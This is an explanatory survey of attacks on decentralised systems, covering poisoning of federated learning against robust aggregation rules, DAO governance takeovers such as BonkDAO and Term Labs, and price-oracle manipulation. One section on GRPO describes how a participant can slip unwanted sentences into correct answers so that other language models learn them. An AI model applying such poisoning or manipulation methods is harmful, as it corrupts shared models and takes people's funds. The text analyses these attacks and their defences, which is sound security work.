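Some of these rules require the number of Byzantine contributors to allow for to be set in advance, but the true number is rarely known. Chen and colleagues prove that if this guess, f̂, is too low, training can go wrong without limit. If it is too high, training still works, but the unnecessary caution disadvantages honest contributors.

The error that a robust aggregation rule introduces depends on how much the honest contributors' data differ. Let G² be the largest average squared difference between the honest contributors' gradients (the slopes that direct training) and their mean. Chen and colleagues construct learning problems on which training either never leaves its starting point or keeps an error of at least f̂G² / (n − f − f̂), however long it runs. They measure this error by the squared slope of the honest contributors' combined loss, which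 would be zero at the best model. The supposed attackers in their construction behave honestly, so the whole error comes from the rule's precautions against attack.

Chen and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, among 16 contributors and combined their updates with a trimmed mean. Four of the contributors sent random numbers. When the trimmed mean was set to tolerate only three malicious contributors, the model's accuracy was between 11% and 26%, depending on how similar the contributors' data were, while guessing would have scored 10%. When it was set to tolerate four, accuracy rose to between 55% and 76%.

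Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment without any attackers. Allowing for seven attackers still lowered performance by 2.4 percentage points when contributors had similar data, and by 22 points when their data were very different. The larger loss is more relevant to decentralised systems that anyone can join, because they tend to attract varied contributors. It is also hardest in these systems to know how many contributors are malicious.

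Nearest-neighbour mixing can improve a rule's guarantee. The server replaces each update with the average of the n − f̂ updates nearest to it before applying Krum or another rule. Chen and colleagues prove that Krum with this step comes within a factor of 84 of the best possible guarantee. That factor is too large to predict performance, but the result shows that the error grows with the number of attackers at the slowest possible rate.

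### Small deviations

Robust rules handle −11 well because it is far from every honest value. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that an attacker can do more damage by staying close to the honest values. Honest updates vary because they come from different data. An attacker can estimate the usual variation for each parameter and send values that stay within it but are always shifted in the harmful direction.

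For example, eight honest contributors might propose changes of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 to a parameter. Their mean and median are both 1. Two attackers then each send 0.5, which is less extreme than the lowest honest value. The ordinary average falls to 0.9, while the median and the mean after trimming two values from each end both fall to 0.85. The robust rules would have stopped a huge false value, but this small one moves them further than it moves the ordinary average. The attackers can repeat this for every parameter in every round, and the errors add up.

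Distance-based rules such as Krum have a related weakness when models are large. The distance between two updates combines the differences in all their parameters, so with a million parameters, ordinary variation adds up to a large distance even between honest updates. A malicious update can therefore differ greatly from the honest average in one parameter without standing out, as long as it is close to the average in the others. Bulyan, a rule from 2018, tries to prevent this by selecting updates much as Krum does and then discarding extreme values for each parameter separately.

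*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much damage small deviations can do. In its tests, 20 contributors trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and two of them could attack by the 2019 method. The attack cut accuracy from 82% to 37% with ordinary averaging, from 81% to 36% with the trimmed mean, and from 62% to 32% with the coordinate-wise median. Krum reached 73% with or without the attack. Without an attack, it was 9 points less accurate than ordinary averaging, but it was the only one of these rules that protected the model in this test.

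### Attackers who never communicate

Many attacks on robust aggregation rely on the attacker's devices pooling their information and sending matching updates. The compromised devices must therefore stay in contact, and such a network is difficult to maintain and easier to detect. Mouri and colleagues designed XFED to test whether this contact is necessary.

Each compromised device in XFED computes an honest update from its own data, then shifts it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the shared model changed in earlier rounds, which every participant can see. Honest updates tend to vary by a similar amount, so a shift of that size seldom looks suspicious. The devices don't communicate with each other and have no information about which aggregation rule the server uses.

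Mouri and colleagues made 20% of the contributors malicious and measured how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost under each defence. The table shows results for the stronger of XFED's two versions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10. FLAME and SignGuard are more recent defences that filter out suspicious updates. FLAME does this by grouping similar updates, and SignGuard does it partly by using the signs of the proposed changes.

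| Defence | MNIST: accuracy without attack | MNIST: points lost | CIFAR-10: accuracy without attack | CIFAR-10: points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 95.0% | 81.4 | 86.5% | 76.5 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 94.6% | 12.2 | 82.4% | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.7% | 15.2 | 80.4% | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.6% | 12.5 | 81.6% | 21.9 |
| SignGuard | 95.3% | 81.2 | 83.9% | 28.4 |
| FLAME | 93.3% | 79.2 | 84.3% | 67.5 |

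The older rules held up better than the newer filters. Mouri and colleagues describe all of these defences as bypassed, but losing 12 points is much less serious than losing 80. On MNIST, several of the newer defences failed when only 5% of contributors were malicious. FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server computes from its own trusted data, gave the best protection. Where the server has no such data, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum, but only when fewer than 20% of contributors are malicious.

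XFED shows that attackers can do serious damage without communicating, but coordination and inside knowledge still help in some cases. On MNIST, the trimmed mean lost 21.3 points to an attack designed against trimming, compared with 15.2 to XFED. On CIFAR-10, the median lost 38.2 points to an attack that used fake participants, compared with 26.1 to XFED.

Researchers disagree about whether attackers could control 20% of a real system. In a network of a million phones, that would mean compromising 200,000 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that attacks on this scale are so impractical that ordinary averaging is enough for deployed systems. Mouri and colleagues reply that malware has silently infected large numbers of devices before, and that attackers using XFED don't need to coordinate the infected devices. The objection is strongest for a company that trains on its own customers'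 phones, and much weaker for an open network in which one person can register many participants without malware.

### Defences with extra information

A defence can work even when most contributors are malicious if the server already knows that certain contributors are honest. EnCAgg, which Zhang and colleagues propose, requires at least two known honest contributors. In each round, the server reduces every update to a point on a plane, preserving as much of the variation between updates as possible. It uses the distance between two of the known honest points as a measure of normal variation and groups points that lie within that distance of one another. It then keeps only the group around the known honest points, and removes any member of that group that lies too far from every known honest point.

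Honest contributors with unusual data may fall outside the group. To include them, EnCAgg generates artificial points around the group's edge and repeats the grouping, so that these points can link the honest contributors to the group. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the full updates of the contributors left in the group.

In the CIFAR-10 test, EnCAgg kept accuracy at 81.0% with two attackers making small deviations. With up to 12 attackers among the 20 contributors, it reached 80.7%, while the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all fell to about 17%. Zhang and colleagues also designed an attack against EnCAgg. The attacker knows the rule and hides the harmful part of an update in the directions that the two numbers leave out. With a malicious share of 60%, EnCAgg's accuracy under this attack was 94.7%, compared with 70% to 76% for the other defences. These results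 are good, but only EnCAgg's designers have reported them, and people with more reason to break it may find a better attack.

EnCAgg relies on somebody being able to vouch for particular contributors, rather than on an honest majority. A group of hospitals could do this. In an open network with anonymous members, it is unclear who would choose the trusted contributors, and an attacker who became one of them would help define what counts as normal.

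*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) still assumes an honest majority but proposes a better way to recognise it. The server compresses and restores each update, then measures what changed, such as the size of the error and the number of values close to zero. Malicious updates that resemble honest ones by distance may react differently to compression. The server gives more weight to contributors whose measurements are closer to the majority's, and then takes a weighted median of the updates. With 9 malicious contributors out of 25, this defence was the most accurate in 7 of 18 tests and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the rest. In all 18 tests, honest contributors had similar data, which is when robust aggregation works best.

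None of these experiments shows that robust aggregation stops backdoors. They measured general damage, and both Chen and colleagues and Shome and Eiers exclude backdoors from their analysis. Limiting the distance from the honest average may do little to stop a backdoor, because honest data so rarely contain the trigger that even a small change to the model may be enough to create one. The attacker also wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, which makes the malicious update look more like the honest ones.

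### Training without a server

Some systems have no central server to combine the updates. Participants can instead jointly run a protocol that combines them and gives everyone the same result. They can also "gossip", where each participant repeatedly exchanges models with a few others and combines what it receives with its own.

In gossip training, each participant receives models from only a few others, so the malicious share it sees can be much higher than the share in the whole network. Suppose 10 of 100 participants are malicious and each honest participant contacts five others at random in every round. The chance that at least three of those five are malicious is about 0.7%. The participant would then have at least three malicious models and at most three honest ones, including its own, so it would have no honest majority. Across the 90 honest participants, this would happen about six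 times in every ten rounds. If attackers can influence who contacts whom, they can make it happen far more often to chosen victims.

When no central server collects the models, a malicious participant can also send different models to different neighbours. Zhang and colleagues cite an attack that varies its harmful updates between groups of participants so that defences based on grouping don't detect them.

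Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning method in which a language model writes several answers to the same prompt and a program or another model scores them. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. The method suits decentralised training because participants can share the work of answering prompts and exchange only text instead of full updates, which are much larger.

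In *Hail to the Thief* (2025), Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen showed that this text can carry an attack. Suppose a program gives 1 point for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one, and four of eight answers are correct. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 1. Standard GRPO applies that advantage to every word of the answer, not just to the part that made it correct. A malicious participant can therefore submit a correct solution containing an unwanted sentence, and the other participants' models learn both.

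In experiments on maths and coding tasks, the attack succeeded up to 100% of the time after as few as 50 training iterations. A median or trimmed mean cannot filter out the poisoned answer, because eight pieces of text have no middle value and the answer's score is legitimate. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen propose one defence for participants who all train the same model and another for those who train different models, and report that these can block up to 100% of attacks. Detection is easier when everyone has the same model, because each participant can check how likely its own copy was to produce the text it received. As with EnCAgg, the figures come from the defences' designers, and the experiments did not involve a live network.

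### When contributors carry different weights

The rules so far count each contributor once, which makes them vulnerable to Sybil attacks, where one attacker poses as many contributors. Open networks often weight contributors by stake instead. Bittensor, for example, does this when its validators rate the work of others. A weighted median sorts the submitted values, adds up their weights from the lowest value upwards, and returns the value at which the sum reaches half the total weight.

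With one vote each, the ten values in the first example had a median near 1. If the participant who sent −11 holds 51% of the weight, the weighted median becomes −11, and the other nine cannot change it even though they all agree. The rule is as robust as before, but it follows the majority of the weight, which one participant now holds.

An attacker with less than half the weight can shift the weighted median but not fully control it. If they hold a share a of the weight and send very low values, the median drops to the point that has a fraction (0.5 − a) / (1 − a) of the honest weight below it. With 20% of the weight, the attacker can move the result from the middle of the honest values to about the 38th percentile. With 40% it falls to about the 17th, and with 49% to about the 2nd. If honest contributors agree closely, even the 2nd percentile is near the middle, so the attacker has almost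 no effect until their share passes 50%, when they control the result completely.

Weights based on behaviour have the same limit. Shome and Eiers point out that once malicious contributors form a majority, the server takes their behaviour as normal, and honest contributors begin to look like outliers.

The proofs for robust aggregation depend on fewer than half of the contributors being Byzantine, which no aggregation rule can ensure. Where accounts are free, an attacker can outnumber 100 honest contributors by creating 101 accounts. Where influence depends on stake, the attacker needs more stake than all the honest contributors combined, and can buy it, borrow it or pay existing holders to submit chosen values. If influence can be bought, the defence holds only while a majority costs more than the attacker expects to gain.

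## How large token holders and fake accounts swing votes

An attacker's costs and gains are easier to estimate for a DAO vote than for shared training, because the treasury, rules and votes are usually visible on the blockchain.

### What a bought vote costs

To pass a proposal, an attacker needs V votes such that:

V ≥ Q and V > O

Q is the quorum and O is the weight of the votes against. The first condition assumes that only votes in favour count towards the quorum. In a DAO where all votes count, it becomes V + O ≥ Q, so opponents can help a bad proposal reach its quorum by voting against it.

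The attack pays if:

T + R − C > 0

T is what the attacker can get for the assets taken, R is what the voting tokens sell for afterwards, and C is the cost of buying or borrowing them. Large purchases push up the price, so C grows faster than V. An attacker who borrows tokens has to return them, so R is zero, but C is then only interest and fees.

The real cost of a bought vote is the purchase price of the tokens minus their resale price. An attacker who buys tokens for $4 million and resells them a few days later for $3.6 million needs the full $4 million up front but loses only $0.4 million. A treasury can therefore be worth attacking even if it holds less than the price of enough tokens to reach a quorum. The same calculation applies to oracles that settle facts by token vote.

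### BonkDAO

BonkDAO governs BONK, a dog-themed memecoin on Solana. On June 30, 2026, an anonymous account proposed a "Sowellian" reform of the DAO. The proposal's two listed actions were to add metadata and to send 4.43 trillion BONK, nearly the whole treasury, to an account the attacker controlled. According to Rekt's *BonkDAO*, the quorum was 1% of the supply, anyone with 100 million BONK (about $460) could make a proposal, and the hold-up time between approval and execution was zero.

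A second account acquired BONK on July 4 and 5 and voted on July 6, the last day. The final count was 882.38 billion BONK in favour and 0.71 billion against. With so little opposition, the only real obstacle was the quorum of 879.95 billion, which the attacker cleared by less than 0.3%. The treasury's tokens moved as soon as voting closed.

Turnout was very low on all three available measures. Rekt puts it at 2.9% but doesn't state what this is a percentage of. The votes cast came to 1.0% of the supply, and the seven wallets that Rekt counts were about 0.04% of the DAO's 18,000 members.

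Estimates of what the attacker paid range from about $4 million to $8 million, and they seem to measure different things. Hypernative's *The Bonk DAO Governance Drain* (2026) values the tokens used in the vote at $4.09 million. The security firm Halborn estimates that the attacker spent $4.4 million on the exchanges Bybit and Binance. Chainalysis, which traces blockchain payments, gives the $8 million figure. The Defiant's *BonkDAO Attacker Moves $19M Loot Into New 'BONK 2.0' DAO* says the attacker bought $8 million of tokens and borrowed more, while Protos takes the $8 million to include the loans.

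Either way, the higher figure implies that the attacker held more BONK than they voted with. Their later sales support this, because about an hour after the vote, the voting wallet began selling $5.3 million of BONK, more than the value of the tokens it had voted with. Spare tokens would have been useful if more opponents had voted. But no published account reconciles the figures, so this explanation is an inference.

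Suppose the attacker paid $4.4 million for the voting tokens and the price of BONK then fell by 10%. The tokens would resell for about $4.0 million, so the vote would have cost about $0.4 million. The $20 million treasury would be worth $18 million, for a profit of 18 + 4.0 − 4.4 = $17.6 million. Warminsky's *Attackers vote themselves $20 million in BONK cryptocurrency* reports a fall of about 7% by that afternoon, and Rekt reports a double-digit fall over the next day.

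This is a profit on paper. The stolen tokens were 5% of all BONK, and selling them quickly would have pushed the price down much further. The attacker sent only $188,000 worth to an exchange and moved the rest to a wallet controlled by three keys. But the attacker needed 0.88 trillion BONK to win the vote and ended up with 5.31 trillion, so they would still have broken even after an 83% fall in price.

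The BonkDAO case was arguably just a DAO working as written, since no code failed, the attacker acquired real tokens, and the transfer was publicly visible for six days. But BonkDAO itself called the proposal malicious and notified law enforcement.

Observers also disagree about whether the proposal was deceptive. Halborn describes the transfer as a hidden clause, while Hypernative considers the proposal plain about what it would do. The text also promised rewards to people who voted yes, which Rekt says never arrived. The promise was false, but it can't have won many votes, since the attacker cast more than 99.8% of them. At most, it discouraged opponents from looking closely. The "working as written" view therefore fairly describes how the vote was won, but it is less convincing as a defence of the result. A rule that lets holders of 1% of the tokens give away everyone's property isn't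 evidence that the holders of the other 99% agreed to it.

A similar dispute arose in 2023, when the investment firm Arca and others built up a stake in the DAO of Aragon, a project that makes DAO software. Aragon described this as preparation for an attack. Arca's chief investment officer rejected the "51% attack" label because the firm had bought its tokens on the open market, according to Blockworks' *Arca Offers Their 2 Cents on Aragon DAO Attack Allegations*.

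### Turnout and concentration

Larger DAOs also decide important matters with a small share of their tokens. In 2026, the lending service Aave voted on a $51 million budget request from its developer, Aave Labs. Protos' *Inside DeFi 007* reports that the request won 52.6% of the vote with less than 8% of circulating tokens taking part, so about 4% were enough to approve it. A delegate who opposed the request blamed its approval on three large addresses linked to Aave Labs. Such low turnout is one reason for the interest in AI delegates.

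Born, Gati and colleagues studied Aave, Uniswap, MakerDAO and Ampleforth in 2022 and 2023 for *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper. The top 100 holders had over 80% of the governance tokens. These figures count addresses, not owners. An exchange may keep many customers' tokens at one address, which makes ownership look more concentrated than it is, while a large holder with several addresses makes it look less concentrated. Most of the top voters were delegates, and the researchers could not identify about a third of the top voters.

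*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* models a whale (a large token holder) that could gain privately from a proposal that harms everyone else. A whale with a larger stake needs to buy fewer tokens to win the vote, but it also loses more when the DAO's value falls. The danger is therefore greatest when the stake is large enough to make control cheap but too small for the whale to bear much of that loss.

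Data on 570 DAOs from 2020 to 2024 fit this prediction. Deposits grew most slowly at intermediate levels of concentration. Overall, weekly growth was 3.9 percentage points lower when concentration was one standard deviation higher. This is a correlation, and deposits can grow slowly for reasons unrelated to whales.

Attempts by outsiders to seize a treasury appear to be fairly rare. *Delegated Control, Agency Conflicts and Endogenous Governance Cycles in Token-Based Platforms* (Fabi, Laturnus and Rossello, 2026), an early draft covering 31 platforms, reports 15 attempts, of which 10 succeeded. The attackers first passed proposals that weakened the voting rules or gave them more control, before trying to take the money. They succeeded mainly where members were inattentive. The draft dates from January 2026, before the takeovers of BonkDAO and others that year.

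### Four other takeovers

Beanstalk, which issued a token meant to stay worth one dollar, is the best-known older case. In April 2022, an attacker took it over with a flash loan, which needs no collateral because the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* describes how the attacker submitted a proposal disguised as a donation to Ukraine and waited the required 24 hours. They then borrowed $1.04 billion, used it to gain a supermajority of the votes, and executed the proposal immediately. Beanstalk lost about $180 million, but the attacker kept only about $75 million, as the price of Beanstalk's token fell by 90%.

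In August 2026, an attacker took about $8.5 million from six lending vaults that Term Labs runs on Ethereum. Depositors could vote only after converting their vault shares into a separate voting token, and almost nobody had done so. According to *Term Finance Governance Takeover*, an incident report by Nexus Mutual, which provides cover against such losses, the main vault had only one eligible voter, an account with 0.05 voting tokens. The attacker deposited 0.5 ETH (Ethereum's currency) and converted the shares, which gave them 90.66% of the votes. Sawinyh (2026) calculates in *Term Finance* that those shares were only 0.017% of the vault. The attacker also put $5 into each of five smaller vaults and held all the votes there.

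The attacker in the Term Labs takeover could meet the 5% minimum participation rule alone, because the 5% referred to voting tokens rather than deposits. *Term Labs $8.5M Governance Takeover Exploit (Explained)* (Anmol, 2026) also lists a 50% support threshold and a voting period of about six days. Approved proposals had to wait seven days before execution, but the first of the attacker's 17 actions set that wait to zero, and later ones moved the money.

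The proposal copied the wording of routine notices, which told depositors to vote yes if they wanted to veto a change. Nexus Mutual's account implies that a yes vote would have approved the attacker's actions. If so, a depositor who followed the instructions would have voted for the theft.

Sawinyh, writing within hours of the attack, argued that the attacker had not needed a majority because the system treated silence as consent. Nexus Mutual's account, that the attacker bought a majority, better fits what happened next. Some depositors converted their shares, which pushed the attacker below 50% in two of the smaller electorates and saved two other vaults. The main vault's largest depositor converted 2,837 shares, but about an hour and a half too late. Had they converted them before the proposal appeared, they could have outvoted the attacker by more than 5,800 to 1. Rekt's *Term Labs* reports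 that the company had not published a full technical explanation.

Token of Power, a small Ethereum project, had only 16,384 tokens. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* reports that in June 2026 an attacker bought a majority of them for 664 ETH. Because the project had no timelock to delay execution, the attacker could then create, pass and execute a proposal in a single transaction. The attacker issued themselves 10 billion new tokens and, according to The Defiant's *Attacker Mints 10 Billion TOP Tokens Through Governance Takeover*, swapped them for 944.2 ETH, worth about $1.58 million.

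The attacker gained about 280 ETH, or $470,000. At the exchange rate implied by the proceeds, the original 664 ETH was worth about $1.1 million. TRM Labs values it at $2.7 million, which would mean that the attacker lost money. If the attacker bought the majority from the same pool of funds that they later drained, much of the 944 ETH they received was their own money.

The least documented case is Hifi Finance, a lending service whose takeover came to light in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* relies on one blockchain researcher, known as Spreek, who said the attacker won control in a last-minute vote, created 25 million governance tokens and then moved about $1 million of users' collateral. The article doesn't give the cost of the votes or the DAO's quorum.

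| Case | How the attacker got the votes | Money used | Taken or lost | Delay after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO, 2026 | Bought and borrowed 1% of the supply | $4 million to $8 million, largely recoverable | About $20 million | None |
| Beanstalk, 2022 | Flash loan | $1.04 billion for one transaction | About $180 million lost, $75 million kept | None |
| Term Labs, 2026 | Converted shares when almost nobody else had | 0.5 ETH and $25 | About $8.5 million | Seven days, switched off by the proposal |
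| Token of Power, 2026 | Bought a majority | 664 ETH | 944 ETH | None |
| Hifi Finance, 2026 | Last-minute vote | Not reported | About $1 million | Not reported |

### Borrowed and paid-for votes

Flash loans suit attacks that fit into one transaction. The BonkDAO attacker needed tokens for longer and borrowed some from marginfi, a lending service on Solana. Such a loan requires collateral and interest, but if the attack lowers the token's price, a borrower can end up better off than a buyer, who would lose money. The borrower can sell the tokens straight after the vote, buy them back for less and keep the difference.

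An attacker can also pay holders for their votes without buying their tokens. The holders of 1% of BONK in effect had a claim on 1% of the treasury, worth about $200,000. Leaving aside any fall in the token's price, an attacker could have compensated enough of them to reach the quorum for about that sum, instead of tying up $4 million. Some might have accepted less, because a holder who expects a proposal to pass anyway loses little by selling their vote.

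BonkDAO's attacker promised voters rewards but didn't depend on them, and reports on the other four takeovers mention no payments to voters. Fabi and colleagues found a few services that reward people for voting, but these services had negligible voting power.

### Whales and fake accounts

Voting rules that count tokens favour large holders, or whales, while rules that count accounts favour Sybil attackers, who control many fake accounts. The BonkDAO attacker gained no extra voting weight from using a second wallet because each token carried one vote. Extra accounts can still make support look broader than it is, and they would defeat a rule that required a minimum number of voters or capped the votes of each account.

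Under quadratic voting, splitting does help. One account with B tokens has √B votes, but k accounts that share them equally have:

k × √(B/k) = √k × √B

The attacker's influence therefore grows with the square root of the number of accounts, so 10,000 accounts multiply it by 100.

Quadratic voting would not have saved BonkDAO even if the attacker had used only one account. The attacker's 882 billion tokens would have produced about 939,000 votes. The 0.71 billion opposing tokens would have produced about 27,000 votes if held in one account, or 65,000 if split equally among six. The attacker's lead would have shrunk from 1,241 to 1 to between 35 to 1 and 14 to 1. By splitting the tokens equally among 100 accounts, the attacker could have made that lead 10 times larger.

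Charging for accounts helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose tokens and accounts cost $1 each, and an attacker wants 1,000 votes. If an account's votes equal the square root of its tokens, one account would need a million tokens, or about $1 million. With 1,000 accounts holding one token each, the attacker needs only $2,000. In general, if a token costs p and an account costs c, the cheapest way to get V votes costs 2V√(pc). Doubling the votes doubles this cost, whereas an attacker with a single account would need four times as many tokens. Proof of personhood, which checks that each account belongs to a different person, is meant to make c very high.

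*Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* points out that a token that is hard to buy in bulk has a similar effect to quadratic voting. Each purchase raises the price of the next, so the cost grows faster than the number of votes. Spreading the purchases across several accounts doesn't lower the cost, because every account buys in the same market. The protection weakens as ownership becomes more concentrated, because a large holder needs to buy fewer extra tokens to swing a vote.

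### Which defences would have worked

The next table applies five common defences to the five cases. The entries are judgements based on the published accounts, since nobody has rerun the attacks with different rules.

| Defence | BonkDAO | Beanstalk | Term Labs | Token of Power | Hifi Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timelock that the proposal can't switch off | Only if someone could cancel the proposal | Only if someone could cancel the proposal | Probably, since depositors could leave | Probably, if traders could withdraw from the pool | Perhaps, if users could withdraw collateral |
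| Balances fixed when the proposal appears | Yes, unless the attacker bought first | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| Higher quorum | Harder, but still profitable on paper | No | Harder, if based on deposits | No | Unknown |
| Council that can cancel proposals | Yes, if it noticed | Perhaps | Yes, if it noticed | Only with a timelock | Unknown |
| Treasury spending cap | Smaller loss | No | No | No | No |

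A timelock, which delays a proposal from taking effect after it passes, helps only if somebody notices the problem and can act on it. BonkDAO members had six days to read the proposal before it passed. After that, they would have needed a way to cancel it, because they could not withdraw individual shares of the treasury. Term's depositors could have left during a seven-day delay, but the vote was able to remove that delay. Sawinyh recommends either delaying any change to a timelock or preventing votes from changing it.

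Slow voting also delays urgent repairs. Less than two minutes after the theft at Term, one of the vault's managers submitted a new proposal, which entered the same voting process.

**Fixed balances.** Many DAOs count the tokens each voter held at an earlier moment, such as when the proposal appeared. This stops attackers from voting with flash loans, because they hold the borrowed tokens only during a single transaction. It would also have excluded the tokens that BonkDAO's attacker acquired on July 4 and 5. An attacker who knew the rule could have bought tokens before proposing, but would have had to hold them for longer. Term's attacker already held their shares when they submitted the main proposal.

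Fixing voting balances when a proposal appears can also exclude defenders. Earlier in 2026, an attacker proposed changing the programs behind hyUSD, a token from the Reserve project. Hypernative, which sells monitoring software and had Reserve's developers as a customer, reports that its software flagged the proposal immediately. Other holders then committed enough tokens to outvote the attacker, who gave up within 24 hours. Those tokens would not have counted if the DAO had fixed balances at the start.

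Late votes are also a problem. BonkDAO's attacker waited until the last day to vote, and Hifi's reportedly waited until the last minute. A DAO can extend the voting period when a late vote changes the result, but this slows the decision.

A higher quorum can deter attackers by making them buy more tokens. With a 5% quorum, BonkDAO's attacker would have needed about $20 million of BONK at the market price. If the price had then fallen by a tenth, they would have lost $2 million on those tokens but gained a treasury worth $18 million. That fall alone would have made the attack unprofitable only if the quorum had exceeded 45% of the supply. In practice, buying even 5% would push the price up sharply and attract attention, so a quorum below 45% might still deter an attacker.

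At Term, a 5% quorum based on all the shares in the main vault would have raised the stake the attacker needed from 0.5 ETH to about 146 ETH. The vault lost 2,842 ETH. No quorum would have stopped the attackers at Beanstalk or Token of Power, because they held a majority of all the votes.

Higher quorums also block honest proposals. A 10% quorum would have defeated Aave's $51 million budget request regardless of whether voters supported it. Sawinyh notes that Term's vaults needed frequent changes and had almost no voters, so an ordinary quorum would have blocked those changes.

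A small council with the power to cancel proposals can act faster than thousands of token holders, but its members have to recognise an attack. Beanstalk's developers saw the fake donation proposal and found it "very strange", but didn't realise what it would do. Term had given its depositors a veto, but they had cast no votes on five earlier veto proposals.

Outside companies sometimes watch for malicious proposals. Faridi (2026), in *Binance Security Team Intervenes to Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, reports that the exchange Binance spotted a proposal aimed at a $1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left. The DAO's delay was useful because Binance was watching, which meant a decentralised system relied on a large central company.

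Attackers can also target councils. In April 2026, an attacker gained the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a financial service on Solana, and took about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). That is more than the combined losses from the five takeovers in the table. A council that can only cancel proposals is a less attractive target than one that can move funds, but its members could still block proposals they dislike.

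**Spending caps.** If BonkDAO had limited payments to 5% of its treasury per month, the attacker could have taken about $1 million in the first month. With the same 10% fall in price, they would still have made about $0.5 million, but members would have had a month to respond before the next payment. The cap would also have forced the DAO to spread large legitimate payments over several months.

Such caps do little when an attacker doesn't use an ordinary payment. The Beanstalk attacker could run any code, the Token of Power attacker created new tokens, and the Hifi attacker moved users' collateral rather than treasury funds. The Term attacker presented the transfer as an investment and raised the limit on that investment to the largest number the program could store.

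**Lock-ups.** A DAO can require voters to lock their tokens for weeks or months. A buyer then bears any fall in price during that time, and a borrower can't return the tokens straight after the vote. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* finds that deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs that reward holders for locking tokens. These DAOs may differ in other ways, so lock-ups may not explain all of the difference. Lock-ups might not have deterred BonkDAO's attacker, who could have absorbed an 83% fall in price. They also discourage honest holders who may need to sell from voting.

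When votes are cheap, an attack can be worth trying even if it is unlikely to succeed. The Block's *DeFi lending protocol Term Finance loses an estimated $8.5 million* (2026) mentions an attacker who spent about $1,800 on tokens in March 2026 to push a proposal that threatened $1.08 million at Moonwell. At a 1% chance of taking the full amount, the expected gain would be $10,800, six times the price of the tokens.

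## How oracles are manipulated

An attacker can take money by manipulating an oracle, without winning a governance vote. A price oracle reports the current price based on a sample of trades on exchanges, so attackers can distort it by trading. A voting oracle reports the answer that token holders choose to a factual question, such as whether two countries signed a treaty. Attackers can distort that answer by buying votes, or by bribing or persuading voters.

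### Moving a reported price

Some price oracles read a single trading pool on the blockchain. A common type of pool holds two assets and keeps the product of their amounts constant, so the ratio between them sets the price. A pool with 1,000 tokens and $1,000 prices the token at $1. If a trader buys 500 tokens for $1,000, the pool then holds 500 tokens and $2,000, and the price is $4. The trader can exploit the false price elsewhere and then sell the 500 tokens back for about what they cost, if nobody else has traded in the meantime. In a pool 1,000 times as large, the same $1,000 would move the price by only 0.2%.

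An oracle is also harder to manipulate if it averages prices over a longer period. If it averages them over half an hour, a trader trying to inflate the result has to keep the price high for much of that time, while others can profit by selling at the inflated price.

The best-known case is Mango Markets, a lending and futures service on Solana. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg sold about 483 million futures on MNGO, Mango's thinly traded governance token, from one of his accounts to another at around 4 cents each. He then bought MNGO on the exchanges that Mango's oracle read, briefly raising its price to as much as 91 cents. The account that had bought the futures showed a paper profit of about $420 million, and Mango let him borrow about $110 million of other customers' deposits against it. His other account had lost the same amount, but he could abandon it.

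Eisenberg returned about $67 million and said that he had used Mango as designed. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024. A judge overturned the verdicts in May 2025, partly because prosecutors had not proved that he told Mango anything false. The oracle had also reported real market prices. Taking the median of several reports doesn't help when every honest reporter takes prices from the same manipulated market.

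### Five-minute Bitcoin contracts

Even one of the world's busiest markets can be vulnerable to manipulation if the sampling period is short enough. Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts on future events. In February 2026 it launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at or above where it started, and nothing otherwise. A new one opens every five minutes.

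The oracle network Chainlink supplied the two prices. Several data firms each compute an average price across many exchanges, independent operators each take the median of those averages, and the network publishes the median of the operators' figures. A manipulator can affect the published price with a large order on Binance, the biggest exchange, because traders who profit from price gaps soon bring prices on the other exchanges into line.

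*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) compared Binance trading before and after the contract's launch. After the launch, the imbalance between buying and selling in the final ten seconds, relative to the rest of the period, was 50% larger than before. The increase was about 3.9 times as large when the contract was still close to even odds, which is when a small price move is most likely to change the winner. In those cases, about a quarter of the final price move reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas real news about Bitcoin's value would have had a more lasting effect.

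Dai and colleagues then picked out the tenth of periods in which the final imbalance was largest compared with earlier trading in the same period. When this late trading went against a side that Polymarket priced at 90% or more, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% for favourites at that price in the other periods. Some of this difference would arise without manipulation, because real late news also causes heavy trading and upsets.

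The study classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the suspicious periods and made at least $2,000 in them. Of 243,000 wallets, 821 met this definition. Together they gained $8.2 million in these periods over two months and roughly broke even in the other periods. Ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. The definition only includes wallets that profited in the suspicious periods, so the group was bound to show a gain in them. It is also not possible to tell from Binance's trade records whether the same people placed the late Bitcoin orders. The $8.2 million does not subtract Polymarket's fees or any losses on Bitcoin.

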